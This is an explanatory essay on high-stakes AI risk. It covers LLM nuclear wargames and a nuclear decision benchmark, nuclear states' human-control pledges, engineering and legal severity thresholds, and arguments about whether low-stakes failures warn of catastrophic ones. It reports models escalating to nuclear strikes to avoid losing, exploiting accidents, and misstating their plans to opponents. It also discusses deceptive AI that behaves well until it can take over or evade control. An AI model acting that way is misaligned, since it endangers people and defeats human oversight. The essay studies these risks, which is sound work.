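GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in only one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. The median of its highest level in each game rose from 175, where a country moves tactical weapons forward, to 900, which falls between a threat against cities and a final warning.

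In one game, the two countries competed for a mining concession that would go entirely to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won the concession. If its caution depended on the harm it could do, it should easily have decided against a nuclear strike over minerals. It seems to have given more weight to the consequences of failing, as some models did in the management tests.

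Payne concludes that a model can look safe under one time frame and be dangerous under another, so testers should try several. That is good advice, but his games can't show that the deadline alone caused the change in behavior, because the games with deadlines used different stories from the games without them. The instructions for one deadline scenario stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the player's country faced destruction and had to consider "all options". The mining story contained neither phrase, so it is better evidence for the effect of the deadline, though it is only one scenario. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

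### The same slip at different heights

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose one of the ten nuclear options, the program might replace it with an option one to three rungs higher. This represented a misunderstood order, an unauthorised action or a technical failure. The chance was 5% if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. The program told the affected model that the escalation was an accident but showed its opponent only the action.

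Comparisons between real agents are rarely this clean. Payne fixed the chance and size of the slip in advance, so the harm depends only on how far the model had already escalated.

| What the model chose | One rung higher | Two rungs higher | Three rungs higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that nuclear use is under consideration (125) | Move tactical weapons forward | Test explosion | Threat against enemy forces |
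| Threaten enemy forces (350) | Tactical strike on a military target | Strike on a military base in the enemy's homeland | Several tactical strikes |
| Several tactical strikes (725) | Threat against cities | Final warning | All-out war |
| Final warning (950) | All-out war | All-out war | All-out war |

An accident from the first row is alarming, but it leaves both countries intact and able to talk. The same accident from the second row starts a nuclear war that neither leader chose, and at 950 any accident destroys the enemy's capital.

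Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and two of them led to all-out war. Both happened to GPT-5.2 in deadline games against Gemini. In one, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program moved this choice up three rungs, the most the rules allowed, to all-out war. In the other, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which the program moved up one rung to all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but his main text makes clear that accidents caused both cases. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game in which each side believed the other was about to strike first.

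Payne takes GPT-5.2's choices as a sign of real restraint, because it stopped short of all-out war even when it was about to lose. He says the same of Claude, which often threatened cities but never went further. The restraint may be real, but it left too little margin for accidents. To be safe from an accidental escalation of three rungs, a model has to stay at least four rungs below all-out war, which means no higher than 575. Claude reached 850 ten times. Suppose it chose that level each time, the chance of an accident was 10%, and accidental escalations of one, two and three rungs were equally likely. Each choice then had a 6.7% chance of ending in all-out war, and the chance of avoiding it all ten times was about 50%, so Claude's clean record owes as much to luck as to its refusal to go further.

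The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation had been accidental, but none ever did. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. Their opponents treated accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of attributing others' actions to their character and overlooking their circumstances.

The opponents had good reason to assume intent, though. Claude's actions went well beyond its announcements in 18% of its moves and Gemini's in 24%, while accidents affected only about 7% of all moves. Admitting an accident might not have helped either, because opponents have little reason to believe a model that often misstates its plans.

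### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a much calmer picture. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published it in August 2026. The benchmark describes a situation and asks a model for one recommendation, instead of having models play against each other. In a crisis, the model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

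Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about the danger that country faced, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran every prompt five times on each of eight models, for about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these responses recommended a threat rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

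A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. So if two officials put the same question to the same model, it could advise one to make a nuclear threat and the other to try diplomacy, each with a fluent justification. Consistency doesn't make a model safe, since Gemini was both the most consistent and the most likely to recommend a strike.

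The details of the prompt also affected how often models recommended nuclear options. On average, they did so in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in the countries' policies. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not significantly lower it for any model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

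### Why the two results look so different

Nuclear use occurred in 95% of games in one study and in under 2% of answers in another. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this apparent conflict, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

Much of the gap comes from counting games rather than choices. Payne's figure is the share of games in which either side reached the tactical level at least once, and an average game contained about 31 choices. The models made roughly 650 choices in all. They went to 450 or above 28 times before the final turn, and the final turns could have added at most 42 more. The rate per choice was therefore between about 4% and 11%, which is still higher than in the benchmark, but by much less.

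The survival formula can also convert a rate per decision into the risk over a whole crisis. If a model recommends nuclear use 1.9% of the time and makes 31 independent choices, the chance that it recommends nuclear use at least once is about 45%. If the rate for nuclear threats and use together is 15%, the chance of at least one threat or use is over 99%. Choices in a crisis aren't independent, because one strike makes the next more likely, but a low rate per decision can still lead to a high overall risk if the crisis is long.

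Incentives explain some of the remaining difference. Payne's models gained territory by escalating further than their opponent and lost it by conceding. In the benchmark, models neither gained by recommending force nor lost by recommending restraint. Its scenarios also had no history, whereas Payne's models remembered earlier threats and betrayals.

According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran earlier wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

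### What a game can and can't tell

Models in a role-playing game may simply be writing the kind of story that the prompt suggests. Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear escalation through wargames with people, give a plausible reason why that story tends to end badly in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Models learn from published texts, and the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Official statements also exaggerate how willing countries are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on sounding willing, and officials' private doubts are rarely published.

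They credit Payne with a careful and innovative method, but think people make a category error when they treat games between models as a substitute for wargames with human players. Such games provide evidence about models and very little about how human leaders would behave. This weakens Payne's broader claims about theories of deterrence, but not his results on the models themselves. A model that learned a distorted picture of nuclear strategy could pass it on to anyone who asks it for advice.

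Payne responds to the criticism that his Cold War setting determined the results by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in it, whichever country they played. This shows that the setting didn't dictate every move, but it could still have made all three models more aggressive.

The scoring is a bigger problem. If only one side launched an all-out attack, the rules treated this as a way to gain territory. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides did so at once. In the two games with fatal accidents, Payne describes Gemini as "annihilated", while GPT-5.2 apparently won. Rules that reward destroying a capital with victory leave out most of what makes nuclear war irrational, including the weapons the victim still has.

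Even so, the rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear use. But GPT-5.2 was losing to the other models in games without a deadline, so a company or an army that chose its models by how often they won would have picked a more aggressive one.

The models' authority in these games is also fictional, since nobody has put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he adds that militaries already use models to advise strategists and will do so more as the models improve. The same article reports that the US military used Claude during its January 2026 raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás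 Maduro.

### What nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements:

| Country | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out |
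| United Kingdom and France | They will maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions |
| China | Human beings must take ultimate responsibility, and weapons systems must remain under human control |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | It supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

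Israel and North Korea are missing from the list.

These promises are useful but vague. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop the weapon. Countries have not agreed on such definitions for nuclear operations, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that national positions on them remain unclear. Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them.

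Nuclear powers are also reluctant to let others hold them to the principle of human control. In late 2025 a UN resolution demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems that use AI. The UN record of a vote on the draft shows 118 countries in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The first four had already promised human control, so they presumably objected to the resolution rather than the principle. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained.

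### The advice behind the decision

A leader can keep sole control of the launch order and still depend on AI for nearly everything they know about the crisis. Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how these systems process and verify information and present it to decision-makers. Better verification could prevent a false alarm from starting a war. Herbert Lin, who studies the security risks of new technology, also argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) for using AI in planning and maintenance, provided that people still make the critical judgements.

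Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that advice from today's AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. These harms could occur even if the model had no hidden goal and could not launch weapons.

Human approval is a weak check if the person's information comes from the system that needs checking. A president who reads a model's mistaken account of an attack would be in the same position as Alexey Grigorev when he approved the deletion of his course platform, but would have only minutes to decide and no hidden backup to restore what was lost. The US, British and French promises are stronger than the others in this respect, because they cover the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. But they don't explain what a person must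 do to control a summary, or how that person would notice an error in it.

Staff with enough time could easily expose some of the weaknesses that Jensen and colleagues found. They could ask a model the same question several times, with the options in a different order, and distrust any recommendation that changed. They could also ask a second model and check its facts against a source that neither model had processed. In a crisis, they might have time to ask only once, and they couldn't tell from that one answer whether another run might have recommended something else.

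## How safety engineering and law define severe harm

Engineers who build weapons and aircraft usually sort hazards into severity classes and demand more reliability in each higher class, a practice that predates AI agents. Lawmakers have recently set severity thresholds for AI, mainly to decide which incidents a company has to report.

### The US military's severity classes

The US Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), has four severity classes for hazards. A hazard belongs to the most severe class in which it meets any one condition.

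| Class | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
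| Negligible | An injury with no lost work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

A significant environmental impact ranks one class higher if it is irreversible. Similarly, a permanent disability ranks above an injury that heals. Reversibility doesn't affect the class of a monetary loss, so a $10 million loss is catastrophic whether or not an insurer pays for it.

Engineers then combine the severity class with a probability. The standard illustrates a "remote" chance as between one in a thousand and one in a million over an item's life. A catastrophic hazard with a remote chance of happening is still a "serious" risk, while a negligible hazard that happens constantly is only a "medium" one. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

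Engineers assess software differently because, according to the standard, the chance of a software function failing is very hard to estimate. They look instead at how much control the software has. The strictest category is for software that controls dangerous equipment by itself, with no chance for anyone to step in, where a failure could be critical or catastrophic. Software that only gives a person information needs less scrutiny. In the formula from the beginning, this means assessing c and S instead of measuring p, which seems a sensible approach to AI agents too. The scrutiny itself is harder to apply to them, because it includes analysing the program's design and code, and nobody can yet read a language model's billions of numerical weights in that way.

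### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft safety in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a limit for how often each class of failure may happen on a large airliner.

| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Passengers are uncomfortable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Passengers are in distress and possibly injured | About 1 in 100,000 |
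| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from fairly rough estimates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them.

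Each class of failure has to be a hundred times rarer than the next less severe class. If a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 200, the expected number of deaths per hour is the same when each occurs at its maximum permitted rate. The misaligned behaviour of the AI agents that Wang and colleagues tested fell by only about a fifth at high stakes, far less than a hundredfold.

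No manufacturer can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour through test flights. Being 95% confident of that rate would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of constant flight by one aircraft. Engineers mostly achieve the rate by combining parts. If two devices each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, and either one is enough to keep the aircraft safe, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

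That calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent, so engineers also have to look for anything that could disable both devices at once. Two copies of the same AI model would be poor backups for each other, because both might misread an instruction in the same way.

The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure be catastrophic, however low its estimated probability. Where safety depends on the crew noticing a problem and responding, the manufacturer should verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It can't rely on an estimated rate of pilot error instead, because the FAA doesn't consider such estimates feasible.

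### The Boeing 737 MAX

A severity class is unreliable if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, the first of them off Indonesia, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that could push the nose down by turning the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS was software with fixed rules, not an AI agent.

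Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the original design, MCAS worked only in steep, high-speed turns. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if one sensor measured a high angle of attack while another measured strong acceleration. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, and removed the acceleration condition, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set MCAS off in ordinary flight.

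Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", and it kept this rating when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Safety rules allow a major failure to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and they don't forbid designs in which a single failure can cause it. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly and correctly. The US House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested how pilots handled the unwanted tail movement, but without simulating the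 faulty sensor that would cause it. A real sensor failure also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key FAA certification engineers did not, nor did the people deciding how much of the approval work to leave to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's Inspector General (2020).

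On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) found that MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up with a switch on the control column. Using the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Like the trading program at Knight Capital, MCAS had no limit on how often it could repeat an action that was manageable if it happened only once.

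The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, turned off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also turned it off, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had treated c in the formula as close to one, but it depended on who was in the cockpit and how fast the aircraft was flying.

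After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It reminded pilots of the procedure for turning off the motor and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Congress also passed a law in 2020 requiring the FAA to have manufacturers document failures and pilot response times more clearly, which is one reason for the 2024 guidance.

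A company deploying an AI agent could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. It might rate the agent as low-risk when the agent only drafts payments, then keep that rating after letting the agent send them. UK AISI made a similar mistake when it was too slow to reconsider its agents' internet access as the models improved.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to report serious incidents involving *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safety of the water supply. Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

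- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. They have 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or harms people's collective interests across several countries.

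The Act doesn't define "irreversible", but the European Commission suggests some signs of it, including having to rebuild physical infrastructure, losing specialised equipment that isn't readily available, contaminating water, soil or air, and losing essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. Under this test, deleting a hospital's patient records could be irreversible unless the hosting company had a hidden copy. The company might not know within two days whether such a copy exists, as PocketOS found. The Commission advises sending an initial report if this is still unclear.

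Requiring a disruption to be both serious and irreversible leaves a gap. If an AI system cut off a region's electricity for a week and engineers then fully restored it, the provider would have to report the disruption only if it met one of the other conditions, for example because someone died. The two-day deadline makes sense if other plants use the same system and might have the same fault, as with Cruise's robotaxis, even though a quick report can't repair irreversible damage.

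The reporting duty may have little practical effect for now. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the postponement covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. The reporting duty is in another chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

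Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but future incidents may not be.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main threshold for harm is far higher than the EU's. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without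 meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", some of which are much smaller. A single injury qualifies if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify before it hurts anyone, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

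New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor has signed the amendment and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

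| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | One death or one case of serious harm to health | More than 50, or one injury after loss of control or access to weights | Same as California |
| Money | No fixed sum | More than $1 billion | Same as California |
| Causes covered | Any incident or malfunction of the system | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes, evading control | Same as California |
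| Is irreversibility mentioned? | Yes, for critical infrastructure | No | No |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California |

California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, which makes it harder for the developer to delay reporting until an internal investigation finishes.

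The causes a definition covers matter as much as its numerical thresholds. The EU defines severe harm by what a system's failure led to, while the two states define it mostly by the kind of act the model committed. An agent that wrecks a factory because it misread a sensor has not committed a cyberattack or a theft, and it may not have evaded anyone's control, so even a $2 billion loss might fall outside the state definitions. This is strange, because many of the recorded harms from agents seem to have come from plain error, though legislators may have meant to leave such accidents to ordinary liability law.

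### Advice on agents that control equipment

Government cybersecurity agencies have been more willing to base the need for human approval on what an action could do. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several allied agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and take part in critical decisions, and they want plants to be able to fail safely if the AI is wrong. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions in such plants.

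A 2026 guide from several of the same agencies, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, covers agents more generally. It puts reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. Leaving that decision to the designers is wise, because an agent that rates its own actions could find reasons to call them harmless, much as Mythos 5 found reasons to treat a real software maintainer as simulated.

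Both documents are advice, and neither sets a maximum failure rate comparable to aviation's. Approval works only if an operator who gets the request "restart pump 3" also knows whether the valve behind it is open, preferably from an instrument that doesn't report through the agent.

### A ten-point scale for agents

Researchers who test agents need a severity scale that covers both a misleading email and a death. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) rates its test scenarios by what an action does to the world, who suffers, whether anyone can undo it and whether the harm has limits.

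| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless and aligned |
| 2 | Misaligned, but trivial and fully reversible |
| 3 | A reversible loss, or minor misalignment that stays inside the organisation |
| 4 | Clear misalignment that misleads an important decision |
| 5 | Irreversible harm to the organisation |
| 6 | Recurring harm, or harm that explicitly affects people |
| 7 | The loss of a last line of defence |
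| 8 | Grave but limited harm to life, liberty or safety |
| 9 | Harm with no predictable limit |
| 10 | Catastrophe, which the researchers left out of the study |

Grade 7 is a useful addition because turning off an alarm hurts nobody at the time but lowers c for everything that happens afterwards. A scale based only on immediate losses would rate it as trivial.

The scale's weakness is that it measures several different things with one number. An irreversible loss to the organisation gets a 5 and a reversible one a 3, so permanently losing a single draft would score higher than a month without working computers. The scale also combines how misaligned the agent was with how much damage it did, which makes it awkward to use for honest mistakes. It works better for ranking the scenarios in one study than for comparing accidents.

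### A town without water

Suppose an AI agent runs the waterworks of a town of 20,000 people and mistakenly shuts off the supply. In one version, an operator notices and restores it within an hour, and nobody is hurt. In another, the supply is off for a week, and four people fall ill and need hospital treatment, but all recover. In a third, the agent runs the pumps dry and destroys them. Borrowed pumps restore the water after two days and nobody falls ill, but the new pumps cost $12 million and take nine months to arrive.

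| | Off for an hour | Off for a week | Pumps destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Negligible | Critical, because at least three people are in hospital | Catastrophic, because the damage exceeds $10 million |
| EU AI Act | Probably no report | Report within 15 days, for harm to health | Report within 2 days |
| California and New York | No report | Report only if the illnesses count as injuries from loss of control | Probably no report |
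| Scale by Das and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Between 3 and 8 | Probably 5 |

Most residents would probably prefer two days without water to a week, but the military standard and the EU rules both rank the destroyed pumps as worse. The military standard counts the cost of the equipment, and the EU rules treat irreversible damage to infrastructure as more urgent. MIL-STD-882E leaves out most of what residents lose during an outage, since its definition of monetary loss covers repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines. If nobody had gone to hospital, the week-long outage could have been rated negligible under the standard, and the provider might not have had to report it under the EU rules.

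The waterworks example assumes that the agent made an honest mistake, which is hard to fit into the California and New York definitions. Neither law defines "loss of control". The harm would also fall short of the $1 billion threshold, because reaching it would take an average loss of $50,000 per resident. These laws require only the model's developer to report, so the waterworks would have no duty to do so unless it had trained a frontier model itself.

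The hour-long and week-long outages could also start with the same command. How long the water stays off depends on when someone notices and whether the pumps restart, and neither is known when the agent acts. A rule for approving actions therefore has to be based on the worst plausible result, which here is the destruction of the pumps. A cutoff that stops a pump when it runs dry, and that the agent can't override, would reduce that worst case to an outage.

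## Whether failures at low stakes give warning of failures at high stakes

Most of what people know about making agents safer comes from mistakes that did tolerable damage, such as an emptied inbox or a database that was restored after a weekend. Dealing with these mistakes is useful practice if more powerful agents fail in much the same ways. But if those agents fail in new ways, a good record at low stakes could lead people to trust an agent just before it does something nobody can repair.

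### Correcting errors as they appear

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an easier part of the alignment problem, which he called low-stakes alignment. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The definition therefore depends on how quickly people can respond as well as on the size of each loss. Knight Capital's setting was not low-stakes, because although the firm lost only about $115 per trade, its router made 4 million trades before anyone stopped it.

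Suppose an agent that handles refunds gets a type of request it never saw in training and makes mistakes. Reviewers mark the errors, the developers retrain the agent on them, and it starts to handle these requests correctly. The developers only need reviewers who can tell a good decision from a bad one, and don't have to foresee the new type of request. Christiano wanted to isolate the problem of telling good decisions from bad ones.

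He also gave a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if all later decisions are good, k the number of decisions by which retraining lags behind, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, below a constant times

ρ × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the agent gains experience. In the table, the constant is 1 and k is 10.

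| Most that one decision can cost | Number of decisions | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| $100 | 100 million | $10 million | 10 cents |
| $10 million | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| $10 million | 100 million | $1 trillion | $10,000 |

A company could afford the losses it made while learning in the first two rows. In the last two, the average still falls with experience, but the limit is too high to guarantee anything, and most companies could go bankrupt long before reaching it.

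The argument fails at high stakes because retraining after an error improves only later decisions, which helps only if people could absorb the harm from the error. When a single decision can be catastrophic, the agent has to handle an unfamiliar case correctly the first time, and its average performance on familiar cases is weak evidence that it will. Christiano's assumption also excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because nobody could correct them afterward.

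He did not claim that the real world is low-stakes. No one has proved that the limit holds for neural networks, though he expected something like it to hold. He also thought that even a low-stakes world could go badly wrong if it deteriorated in thousands of small steps that people did not understand.

### Why a dangerous system might fail early

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They think institutions mostly keep the stakes low until a technology has proved reliable. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more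 than 20 years to develop because each round of driving had to be safe enough to justify a larger one.

A badly misaligned system would therefore have many chances to fail before it controlled anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

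This works well for a system that lacks common sense, but another system might behave well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can also inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. People can also limit what the system can reach and install fail-safes. These limits and fail-safes are probably the best part of their case, because they work even if nobody catches the deception.

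They admit that their argument might not hold if competition pushed companies to skip precautions, or if one company's agent controlled nearly every consumer device, so that its first serious mistake destroyed data everywhere. They also leave out military AI, so their argument is no reason to worry less about the advice models might give in a nuclear crisis.

In the essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect AI to improve quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They want society to become better at absorbing failures, and treat alignment as one defence among many.

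They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Their tests suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the idea of AI as a normal technology holds only until some discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. In a separate note on Substack, Narayanan writes that people can stay in control if they oversee the process at enough points. A fully automated loop could remove those points, and he thinks regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power.

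### A test that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They argue that any AI people can safely test could not take over if it tried, so its good behaviour shows only what it does without that option. What researchers learn from it has to carry over to an AI that does have the option, because if it doesn't, nobody will be left to try again. This argument doesn't depend on how fast companies adopt AI.

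They compare this to trying out a colleague, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. During the trial, the townspeople can still overrule Bob and refuse him the job, so he has good reason to behave whether or not he is trustworthy. He also never has an army he could use to intimidate a parliament.

Researchers could try to simulate the real opportunity, or read the AI's internal states to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI thinks, which researchers could have checked only on weaker systems. The AI might also change as it becomes more capable or builds its own successors. Engineers sometimes build machines that work in places where they could never test them, as with some space probes, but they understood those machines far better than anyone understands AI.

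People with similar worries cite the history of steam power. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, about 70 years after the first commercial steam pump, and is said to have crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes. Pumps had never needed brakes, so experience with them gave no warning of this failure.

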